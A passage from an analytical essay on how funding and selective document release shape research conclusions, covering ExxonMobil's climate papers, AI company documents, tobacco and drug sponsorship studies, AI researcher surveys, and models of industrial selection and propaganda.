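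Both sides also argued about money. Swarup cited a review by Kimberly Neuendorf, a specialist in content analysis, that criticised the study. Supran and Oreskes point out that ExxonMobil had hired her to write it for use in its defence against lawsuits, and that Swarup said only that she had written it "at ExxonMobil's request". ExxonMobil complains that Rockefeller money paid for the original study. Supran and Oreskes disclose support from the Rockefeller Family Fund. Inside Climate News names a separate foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which also helps to finance the news site. Swarup should have disclosed the payment, but who funded the study or the review does not determine whether the coding was sound. In their reply, Supran and Oreskes write more about who paid Neuendorf than about her criticisms of the method.

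The filter has a weakness that the company did not raise in its objections. Without the filter, 61% of the internal papers are mixed, 22% express doubt and only 17% acknowledge human-caused warming without reservation, far fewer than the four in five a reader might expect. Even so, 78% of the internal papers accepted human-caused warming at least in part, against 19% of the original advertorials.

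The comparison is also limited by timing, because only 4 of the 20 internal papers that took a position date from 1989 to 2004, when the advertorials ran. The files therefore show what Exxon's staff thought around 1980 much better than what executives thought when they approved the advertisements. The peer-reviewed publications do overlap in time with the advertorials, so the contrast between those two is more reliable.

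Implicit acknowledgements should also carry the same weight in advertorials as in scientific papers. From 2005 onwards, most advertorials that took a position acknowledged warming, but 14 of those 15 did so only implicitly, and Supran and Oreskes call most of these acknowledgements ambiguous. That is fair, but under the same rule, scientific papers counted as acknowledgements when they merely assumed that emissions cause warming.

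These counts cannot show why the company ran the advertisements. The best evidence of its intent, at grade 4, is a 1988 Exxon memo that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science.

### Scoring Exxon's own projections

Some of the texts contained graphs of future temperatures, which researchers can check without judging anyone's wording. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found 16 projections in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists built or ran the models behind 12 of them, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside research.

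The team converted each graph into numbers, then compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate from the year of publication to 2019 or the projection's last year, whichever came first. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) matched observations within the statistical uncertainty. A projection can go wrong because its author misjudged future emissions, even if the climate model is good. When the team allowed for this, 12 of the 16 (75%) matched.

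They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of a forecast of no warming. Suppose the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade and a model had projected 0.25°C. The model was wrong by 0.05°C and the forecast of no warming by 0.20°C, so the score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than the forecast of no warming scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists from the same era averaged 69%.

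A forecast can turn out right by luck, so the error ranges that Exxon's scientists gave are better evidence than accuracy of how confident the company's managers were at the time. Those ranges averaged ±21%, close to the ±16% of independent researchers, and they excluded the possibility that emissions would cause no warming.

The projections also allow an unusually direct comparison between private and public statements. Exxon's 1982 projection implied that the world would be about 1.3°C warmer with 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air than with 450. In a 2015 speech, Rex Tillerson, then ExxonMobil's chief executive, compared the same two levels and said that nobody really knew what the difference would be, because "the models simply are not that good". By then three decades of observations had supported the 1982 model, though Tillerson may have distrusted it because of its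 age.

Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their shares in these companies. They disclose this in the paper, and readers who distrust them can redo the arithmetic from the published graphs.

### AI company documents that have become public

The largest release of internal papers about AI so far comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million when it was a nonprofit, accuses its leaders of misleading him about its move towards a for-profit structure. OpenAI denies this. Courts had unsealed more than 100 emails, texts and diary entries before the trial, according to Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails*. More exhibits have followed since late April 2026, and The Verge (2026) has been listing them as they appear. They include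 a June 2015 email exchange in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, set out a five-part plan for an AI lab.

Fortune (2026) considers the private diary of OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman the most damaging exhibit. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that he was uneasy about professing a commitment they might drop three months later. These entries are good evidence of what one founder was thinking about money and control in 2017. But they aren't evidence of whether OpenAI described the dangers of AI honestly, because they concern the company's structure and the assurance went to a donor, not the public.

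Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony, and the judge told the court that the case depended on whom the jurors believed. Each side chose its exhibits to win an argument about promises, not to answer questions about AI risk.

Documents from Meta, a social media company that also develops AI, deal more directly with harm. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a set that four staff members gave to the US Congress. The staff allege that Meta hid research on the risks its apps and virtual reality headsets posed to children, and deleted or edited evidence. They also say company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, such as data on children who used the headsets. Meta says any deletions would have protected the privacy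 of minors.

These papers can show that staff raised the problem, in some cases as early as 2017, and perhaps who told them to stop collecting data. They can't show how many children came to harm. Nor can they show how often Meta dealt with such warnings properly, because staff who want to expose a failure have little reason to copy files about problems the company fixed. The alleged legal advice resembles what a tobacco company's lawyer advised in 1986. Following such advice would leave no private findings to compare with the public statements.

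An earlier leak, by the former Meta employee Frances Haugen, included internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers' mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think such leaks probably indicate a much larger volume of suppressed research. That may be true, but a leak shows only that some unpublished research exists, and nobody outside the companies knows how much more there is. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also write that ExxonMobil chose not to disclose its climate findings, which is hard to reconcile with the dozens of papers its scientists published.

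Both sets of Meta papers are about social media and headsets, but in August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document about AI, a rulebook of more than 200 pages for the company's chatbots. Some passages allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. The rulebook shows what Meta permitted but not how often its chatbots behaved that way.

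### One private statement beside a public one

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised in its public announcement to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever sent Musk, Altman and Brockman an email about the risk that publishing powerful AI research could help someone build a dangerous system. He thought OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

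Under rules like those of Supran and Oreskes, a coder would label the email "acknowledge" and the announcement "no position", since the announcement did not discuss the danger. These two documents alone would suggest that a private worry was missing from the public account. On the day of the launch, however, an interviewer asked Altman and Musk what would happen if a villain used their technology, and Altman replied that many AI systems in many hands would probably stop the occasional bad actor. If the coder includes the interview, the public label becomes "mixed" and the gap between the private and public descriptions of the risk shrinks.

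The remaining discrepancy concerns OpenAI's plans. In the same interview, Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but in his email Sutskever envisaged something else. This doesn't prove concealment, because two or three texts are too little evidence to tell a hidden plan from a change of mind. Sutskever was responding to an article about the dangers of open AI research, so he may have changed his mind after the launch.

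Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email. OpenAI published the email in 2024 to support its argument that Musk had known about and accepted the move away from openness.

### How many documents a fair comparison needs

The number depends on the size of the gap. Let *p* be the share of private texts that acknowledge a risk, and *q* the share of public texts that do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs roughly this many texts on each side:

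n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

If 80% of private texts and 60% of public ones acknowledge the risk, n is about 80. If the shares are 70% and 60%, it is about 350. For a gap as wide as 80% against 20%, which is close to ExxonMobil's, the formula underestimates n because the samples are so small, but an exact calculation still gives only 12.

These figures count only texts that take a position. In the ExxonMobil study, 20 of the 32 internal papers did. At that rate, a researcher who needs 80 usable private texts and 80 usable public ones would have to collect about 130 of each. The number is higher for emails, because ten replies in one argument aren't ten independent observations. The roughly 100 documents unsealed before *Musk v. Altman* are therefore far too few, and those about money, control and who should be chief executive would still have to be removed.

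Researchers who code AI companies' texts would also need a different way to identify reasonable doubt. Supran and Oreskes could use the dates of the IPCC's conclusions, but no such conclusion exists for many claims about advanced AI, so public doubt is not in itself a sign of deception. For narrower claims, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, the company's own test results could serve as the standard. Researchers would also need to check whether private texts are calmer than public ones, as well as whether they are more worried. Oil companies played down a danger in public, but AI companies often warn about their own products, so the private texts might be the calmer ones.

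Selective release is harder to fix than a small sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 internal texts about a risk, of which 600 acknowledge it and 400 doubt it, and its public statements divide in the same proportions, so its private and public positions match. A plaintiff who wants to show that the company knew of the danger obtains and releases 20% of the texts that acknowledge the risk and 5% of those that doubt it. The public then sees 120 texts that acknowledge the risk and 20 that doubt it, so 86% of the private texts appear to acknowledge it, instead of 60%. If the company chose the texts and reversed those rates, the public would see 30 that acknowledge the risk and 80 that doubt it, and the share would appear to be 27%. Releasing four times as many texts of each kind would not correct either figure.

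Journalists then make their own selection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that text messages between Altman and a former OpenAI executive became the subject of memes and parody songs, but this attention doesn't show how much the messages matter.

A legislature or regulator could avoid much of this by demanding every document of one kind, such as all the safety reviews a company carried out before releasing its models. Comparing thirty such reviews with thirty public statements about the same models could detect only a large gap, of about 35 percentage points or more. But the reviews would be a better guide to what the company believed than 300 emails chosen by someone who was suing it.

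## Measuring whether funded authors reach different conclusions

Few funders will ever have to give their letters to a court, but most of the research they fund is public, so anyone can check whether its conclusions differ from those of research funded by others. Such a difference is a funding effect, which is grade 2 evidence.

### How a funding-effect study works

Researchers start by defining the literature, for example every review of passive smoking published between 1980 and 1995. They fix the search before reading any conclusions so that they can't leave out papers that don't fit the pattern they expect. Coders then sort the conclusions into categories by written rules. Ideally, someone first removes the names, affiliations and acknowledgements, so that the coders' opinion of a funder can't affect the label. Another person records each author's ties to funders without seeing the labels.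 The researchers then compare the conclusions of authors with and without ties. They adjust for other differences, usually with a regression, which estimates whether ties still predict the conclusion among papers of similar quality, date and topic.

How coders classify neutral results can change the size of the gap between funded and independent studies. Food Politics' *Industry funding analysis of the week* (2025) summarises a comparison of 44 studies of meat and cardiovascular risk. Of the 29 studies with links to the meat industry, 6 were favourable to meat, 23 were neutral and none was unfavourable. Of the 15 independent studies, 4 were neutral and 11 unfavourable. Counting neutral results as good for the industry gives 100% for the industry-linked studies and 27% for the independent ones, a gap of 73 percentage points. Counting only favourable results gives 21% and 0%, a gap of 21 points.

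Adjusting for quality can also mislead. If a funder influences conclusions by making studies worse, comparing only equally good studies misses part of that influence. Researchers should report the gap both before and after adjusting.

### 106 reviews of passive smoking

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) used this method on 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the counts:

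| Authors | Concluded "not harmful" | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 (94%) | 2 | 31 |
| Without ties | 10 (13%) | 65 | 75 |

The odds of an outcome are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't. For authors with ties, the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. For the others they were 10 to 65, or about 0.15. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the odds ratio:

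(29 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 65) ≈ 94

After Barnes and Bero adjusted for quality, peer review, year of publication and the diseases covered, the ratio was 88.4.

Authors with ties found no harm 94% of the time and the others 13%, so those with ties were seven times as likely to find no harm. The odds ratio is much higher because odds ratios become very large when one group is close to 100%. The BMJ wrongly reported it as "88 times more likely", and Bero used nearly the same words at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

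The figure of 88 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.4 to 476.5, mainly because only two of the tied reviews did not find passive smoking harmless. The unadjusted ratio would have been 61 with three such reviews and 195 with one. Even the bottom of the interval is a very large effect, so the direction is not in doubt.

Barnes and Bero predicted that the reviews finding no harm would be of poorer quality, would tend to come from symposium proceedings without peer review, and would have authors with industry ties. The regression supported only the last prediction. Bero concludes that sponsorship appears to influence conclusions independently of quality. The association with industry ties remained after adjusting for quality, but the interval for quality's own odds ratio ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, which is too wide to establish whether quality mattered.

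Three quarters of the reviews did not disclose their funding, which makes ties easy to miss. Suppose coders had overlooked the ties behind 15 of the 31 reviews, 14 of which found no harm. Of the 90 reviews counted as independent, 24 would then have found no harm, or 27% instead of 13%. Poor disclosure therefore tends to make a funding effect look smaller than it is.

These counts can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have hired reviewers who already doubted the danger. They also can't show which side was right. Judging that requires evidence on smoke itself. In 1986, reports by the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease.

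### A more typical effect

Tobacco is an extreme case. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review also co-written by Bero, covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51) and 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked.

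These are risk ratios, which divide one percentage by another, so the passive smoking figure to compare them with is the risk ratio of 7, not the odds ratio of 88. If 60% of independent studies favoured a drug, a risk ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 80% of sponsored studies did. The odds ratio for the same two percentages would be about 2.7.

The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions matched their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Cochrane attributes the overall gap to biases that the standard checks miss, though it rates the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Some of the gap might also reflect better products, if companies mainly sponsor trials of products they have good reason to think will work, but that would not explain why the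 conclusions matched the results less often.

Large ratios in other fields need the same care. Food Politics' *Meat industry* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of 500 nutrition studies, the 78 with meat industry involvement were "16 times more likely" to favour meat. Taken literally, this means at most about 6% of the independent studies favoured meat, since the share among industry-linked studies can't exceed 100%. If 16 is an odds ratio, the shares could be 80% for industry-linked studies and 20% for independent ones, a fourfold difference.

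### A million sentences from university energy centres

Almond, Du and Papp (2022) used software instead of human coders. They collected reports from 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to Treehugger, the centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford listed fossil fuel companies as major funders, and the other 23 served as a comparison group.

The software, VADER, uses a list of words with positive or negative scores. It adds up the scores in a sentence and converts the total into a number between −1 and +1. The researchers ran it on 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. Using software solves the blinding problem, because knowledge of the funder can't affect the scores, but software can also consistently measure the wrong thing.

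Almond and colleagues report in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, their own summary for Springer Nature Communities, that university energy centres heavily funded by the fossil fuel industry wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewables. These centres were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, a trade body. Centres less dependent on fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. The fossil-funded centres' reports and tweets were also more positive when they named the centres' funders.

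The evidence is weaker than a million sentences might suggest, because the comparison is between three centres and 23 others. Anything besides funding that sets those three apart could also explain the gap.

### The objections from Columbia

*Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) defends Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. Bordoff and Heal both work at Columbia, and Bordoff is the centre's founding director (*Statement to Columbia Committee on Research Funding from Fossil Fuel Companies*). The centre takes oil and gas money. It describes contributions as "general use gifts" that it can allocate as it likes (*Response to Nature Climate Change Study*, 2025). Bordoff and Heal thus have a conflict of interest, but they quote the sentences and scores they object to, so readers can check most of their points.

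They first note, correctly, that the study does not measure whether funding influenced anyone. Almond and colleagues acknowledge in the article that they have no causal evidence, but in their summary they accuse the three centres of systematically promoting the fuels their funders favour.

The most technical objection is that VADER scores the mood of a whole sentence rather than its attitude to gas. Bordoff and Heal tried "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" and got a very positive 0.735. They are right, and VADER also counts the word "natural" as positive. Its word list gives "happy" 2.7 and "natural" 1.5, and it converts a total of *s* into *s*/√(*s*² + 15), so the sentence's total of 4.2 becomes 0.735. "Natural" scores 0.36 by itself, so a flat statement such as "Roughly half of buildings use natural gas for heating" counts as positive.

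Every mention of natural gas gets this bonus, whoever writes it, so comparisons between gas and other fuels are unreliable. Comparisons between centres are less affected, because the centres all use the term "natural gas".

Bordoff and Heal also gave ChatGPT the 1,556 sentences about natural gas from their centre's reports and asked what attitude to gas each expressed. VADER had rated 68% positive, 16% neutral and 16% negative, while ChatGPT rated 24% positive, 65% neutral and 11% negative. This is good evidence that VADER exaggerated how favourable the centre was to gas. But they reran only their own centre's sentences, and if the other centres' scores fell just as much, the gap between them would remain. Even in ChatGPT's ratings, positive sentences outnumber negative ones by about two to one.

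About a third of the 1,556 "sentences" were other text, such as text from tables, page headers and equations. VADER rated almost 80% of these items positive. The researchers should have removed them, but doing so would only have lowered the positive share from 68% to about 62%.

The objection about the comparison group is more damaging. The Columbia centre writes about geopolitics and energy markets, while many of the other centres concentrate on climate and sustainability. A report on Russian gas exports will discuss gas differently from a report on methane leaks, whoever funds them. This difference could entirely explain the main findings, as Bordoff and Heal say, but they don't test whether it does. A fair test would compare reports on the same subject, such as gas exports, from centres with and without fossil fuel money.

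This objection applies less to the finding about funders' names, because a centre's subject doesn't obviously make it write more favourably about its own donors. But reports include thanks to their funders, and Bordoff and Heal show that VADER gave a score of 0.89 to a page containing acknowledgements. Some of the apparent warmth towards donors may therefore come from the acknowledgements, and removing them would show how much.

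Finally, Bordoff and Heal accuse Almond and colleagues of choosing which results to highlight. The shorter version of their critique, *Comments on Almond et al*, points out that centres with less fossil funding were more favourable to oil than those with more, although most of the funders earn far more from oil than from gas. The centres with less fossil funding also scored gas above wind. This criticism is fair. Almond and colleagues could reply that the policy argument was about gas, which its supporters presented as a cleaner stopgap, but they should still have presented the oil result alongside the gas result. The wind result may partly reflect the bonus for "natural".

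This leaves weak grade 2 evidence that three centres wrote more favourably about gas than 23 others. Human coders could provide better evidence by reading matched reports with the centres' names removed and recording whether each report recommends using more gas.

### What surveys of AI researchers show

No known study of AI risk codes papers blind and compares them by funder. The closest substitutes are a few surveys that group researchers by employer.

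*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024. Among those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. However, the question was about trust in companies, not how dangerous AI is, and people who distrust AI companies may avoid working for them. The sample is unweighted, so it represents only the experts who replied.

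A survey by University College London (UCL) found a smaller difference on a question with money directly at stake. About 25% of respondents in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public (Tech Brew, 2025). Academics' answers were closer to the public's.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked respondents whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among AI safety researchers. The survey had 111 respondents, but the industry and safety averages appear to come from only 14 and 7 people, because every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14 and every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7.

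With groups that small, the difference of 0.30 between industry and academia is less than its standard error of about 0.36, so it could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and academics is too wide to be easily explained by chance. But most of the safety researchers came through one fellowship in AI safety, and people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to apply for one. Industry respondents also disagreed more strongly than academics did (1.86 against 2.29) that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, the opposite of what we would expect if their answers simply followed commercial interest.

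### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

Critics have also argued that funding shaped the best-known survey of AI researchers. In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to this version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high figures.

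Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspected AI Impacts' funding had influenced its survey questions. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both linked to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI among the main threats to humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He objected that some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

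Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers believe in this risk. She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against it, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people think.

Dietterich's objection doesn't apply to the question that produced the 5%, because its wording doesn't make that assumption. Van Erven's objection does apply and is serious, because two people who answer 5% may have quite different events in mind. The complaint about funding is only grade 1, because the money shows a conflict of interest but nobody has produced evidence that a funder requested, edited or even saw the questions.

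The UCL survey was funded by a British public research programme, according to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation (2025), and also differed in method. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and coded the answers by hand. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the focus on long-term dangers and criticise AI Impacts' framing.

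The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about fraud. Answers to an open-ended question show what is most on people's minds, which is a poor guide to how large they think a risk is. O'Donovan and colleagues recommend that policymakers work on present concerns "rather than speculating on future potential risks", but the 3% can't justify that recommendation.

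The number also depends on how they coded the answers. Another 4% fall in a separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will follow human values and stay under human control. Combining the two categories would give as much as 7%, about the same as the share who named jobs.

Both surveys may also have missed people with different views. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% took part. UCL invited 99,516 and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who began the survey. The responses it analysed amount to 4.3% of those invited. Results can depend greatly on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on the subject at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

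A randomised survey could separate the effect of question wording from the effect of who was surveyed. Teams with different funders would each write their own questions about the same risk, and each respondent would get one team's version at random. If answers differed between versions by more than chance would explain, the wording would be responsible. Researchers would need to repeat this with several teams per funding source before attributing the difference to funding, because one team's wording may reflect only its own habits.

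### A funding-effect study for AI

A survey measures opinions, so a study of published research is still missing. A good place to start would be papers published since 2023 that test whether language models deceive their users or developers. AI companies, universities and philanthropically funded groups all publish such tests.

There is no equivalent of a Surgeon General's report to establish how dangerous these models are, so coders could not label a conclusion right or wrong. They could instead record whether a reader who believed the paper should become more worried about the model, less worried or neither. One coder would apply this scale to the results and another to the conclusion, each without seeing the other part. If the conclusions of funded papers were consistently more reassuring or more alarming than their results supported, the researchers could detect that without knowing how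 dangerous the models are. The coders would also list any predictions that specify a date, so that others could score them later, as Supran and colleagues did with Exxon's temperature projections.

The researchers would first record ties recent enough that a journal would require an author to disclose them. They would add company shares and free computing power, and search grant databases and CVs instead of relying on what authors disclose. To blind the coders, they would replace the names of authors and models with labels. Coders can still recognise some AI papers from their style or the scale of their experiments, so they should guess each paper's funder at the end, and guesses much better than chance would show that the blinding had failed.

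A study should not treat "industry" as a single category. A company benefits if its own model looks honest, but it may also benefit if AI in general looks too dangerous for less careful rivals to build. The effects of these two interests could cancel out in an average. The researchers would need to write down in advance which conclusion each funder would prefer, including donors who fear AI and organisations known for dismissing the danger.

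Researchers could reduce confounding by comparing how a company's staff assess their own models and their rivals'. Suppose 70% of a company's papers on its own models are reassuring, compared with 50% of its papers on rival models. The staff's general beliefs about AI can't easily explain this gap, because they would affect both figures. The company's models may really be better, though, so the researchers would also check papers by outsiders. If 55% of outsiders' papers on the company's models are reassuring, compared with 50% of their papers on the rivals' models, better models account for about 5 of the 20 points, and the other 15 need another explanation.

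As with company documents, detecting a difference between 60% and 80% would take about 80 papers in each group. The comparison between a company's own models and its rivals' models would take more. Researchers should publish their coding rules and planned comparisons before anyone reads the papers, so that they can't choose which comparisons to highlight after seeing the results.

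## How choosing whom to fund can shift a field

A funder can change what a field concludes without changing any researcher's mind. It can fund people who already favour methods or topics that suit its interests, without ever asking them to alter a result. The money lets them produce more work, which shifts the field's overall findings. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). The resulting funding effect can be large even if every funded researcher can truthfully say that the money did not change her views.

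### The heart rhythm drugs

Holman and Bruner take their main example from cardiology. In the late 1970s, some cardiologists thought drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats would also prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that common drugs of this kind could make the problem worse, and his colleagues judged drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic, judged drugs by whether the heartbeat became regular, a test that takes days or weeks instead of years and costs far less.

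Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair their conference on how regulators should assess the drugs, where one speaker called measuring deaths "unreasonably expensive". By the mid-1980s, even researchers without company funding were using the heartbeat measure.

A large trial then counted deaths and found that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands, and possibly hundreds of thousands.

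Morganroth recommended much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with the companies, which supports the idea that they selected him for his methods and did not change them. The companies also selected against Winkle, cancelling his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. But this also gave any colleague who heard about it a reason to keep doubts quiet. Industry funding did not silence everyone, since many researchers who received it helped to lead the trial that exposed the danger.

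### The model of industrial selection

To find out whether selection could mislead a field by itself, Holman and Bruner simulated researchers whom money cannot sway. Twenty of them choose between no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time. Their methods differ, so a researcher who counts regular heartbeats as successes might record 50% for the drug. Each round has four steps:

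1. Each researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the option she thinks is better, and shares the results with colleagues.
2. Everyone updates their beliefs using their own results and their colleagues'.
3. The company funds researchers whose methods make the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin, and they run extra trials.
4. There is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer replaces her and copies the method of someone already in the field, with more productive researchers more likely to be copied.

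The chance that a newcomer copies a given researcher equals that researcher's share of all trials. If an average researcher runs 75 trials and a company pays for 100 more, the newcomer is 2.3 times as likely to copy her as an average unfunded colleague.

Company funding made the field less likely to reach the correct conclusion that no treatment was best. Even grants that paid for only 20 extra trials had a clear effect, and larger grants did more harm. The funding did not have this effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company could not favor one method over another.

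Holman and Bruner also added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers. This made the outcome worse, because company money had helped some of them become productive. The agency improved the outcome only when it ignored company-funded trials in judging productivity.

*Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, an online discussion of idealised models, treats this result as a counterexample to the claim that industry money corrupts science by corrupting researchers. That treatment is about right, because one simulation is enough to show that a field can go wrong while all its members stay honest, but it can't show how often this happens or how large the effect is in a real field.

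One weakness of this model is that the simulated company knows in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) removed that assumption in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*. Their company had to learn which of 100 scientists produced results it liked by funding them and watching what they published. It still disrupted the scientific consensus, and when methods varied widely it could push the field towards the wrong answer. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubt that a public agency could reliably identify company-funded work, because funding sources are so poorly disclosed.

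### Six rounds of funding

Suppose that 100 researchers study whether chatbots harm lonely users. Eighty follow users for a year, and 30% of their papers are reassuring. The other 20 give users a questionnaire after a week, and 70% of their papers are reassuring, because slow harms have had no time to appear. At first, each researcher writes one paper per round. Then a company starts funding all the researchers who use the one-week questionnaire, which lets each of them write three.

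After each round a quarter of each group retires. Newcomers learn the method of whoever trains them, and researchers train newcomers in proportion to the papers they write. If *s* is the share of researchers who use the one-week test, their share in the next round is:

0.75*s* + 0.25 × 3*s*/(1 + 2*s*)

| Round | Researchers using the one-week test | Their share of papers | Reassuring papers in the whole field |
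| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before funding | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| 1 | 20% | 43% | 47% |
| 2 | 26% | 51% | 50% |
| 3 | 32% | 59% | 53% |
| 4 | 39% | 65% | 56% |
| 5 | 45% | 71% | 59% |
| 6 | 52% | 76% | 61% |

By the sixth round most papers are reassuring, although the chatbots are the same and nobody has changed their mind. If the company stopped paying after round six, the share of reassuring papers would fall only to 53%, because 58% of researchers would be using the one-week test by the next round.

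A funder can select topics in the same way. The tobacco industry paid for research on other causes of cancer to draw attention away from smoking. Its research council supported Wilhelm Hueper, a National Cancer Institute scientist who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer.

### Passing on only the convenient results

A large supply of favourable papers also helps anyone who wants to mislead people outside the field. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a propagandist who only chooses which results to pass on, and never funds or alters research.

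In their model, option A works half the time. Option B works slightly more often (0.5 + ε), but the scientists and policymakers don't know whether its success rate is that or slightly below half (0.5 − ε). Scientists who favour B test it, share their data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Policymakers start out doubting B, run no tests and listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every result and forwards to policymakers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time.

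If B succeeds *s* times in *n* tests, Bayes' rule changes the odds that B is better as follows:

new odds = old odds × [(0.5 + ε)/(0.5 − ε)]^(2*s* − *n*)

With ε = 0.1, each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5.

Suppose ten scientists each test B ten times and get 8, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 4 successes. A policymaker who is initially 25% sure that B is better (odds of 1 to 3) becomes more than 99.9% sure if she sees all ten studies. If she hears only from one scientist who got six successes, she becomes 43% sure. The propagandist then sends her the two studies with four successes, and she falls to 13%. Both studies are real and competently done, but she is now further from the truth than when she started.

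Listening to more scientists protects her. If she had heard from five of them, with 7, 6, 6, 6 and 5 successes, the same two studies would have left her 79% sure that B is better. Learning how the propagandist works would also protect her. If she knew that there were ten studies and that he forwards every unfavourable one, she could infer that none of the seven she had not seen was unfavourable. She would then be about 98% sure that B is better, even after hearing from only one scientist.

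In the simulations, small studies helped the propagandist most, because they often point the wrong way by chance. Weatherall and colleagues found that adding scientists could make policymakers' beliefs worse if each policymaker still listened to the same number of scientists, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. They conclude that forwarding other people's results can work better than commissioning research, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

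The model has only one propagandist, whereas people with opposing interests argue about AI risk. Opposing propagandists can partly correct each other. In the example, if a rival forwarded every study favourable to B, the two propagandists together would give the policymaker all the results that could change her view. This works only if she hears equally from both, and the better-funded one will usually reach her more often.

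### Why selection looks like influence

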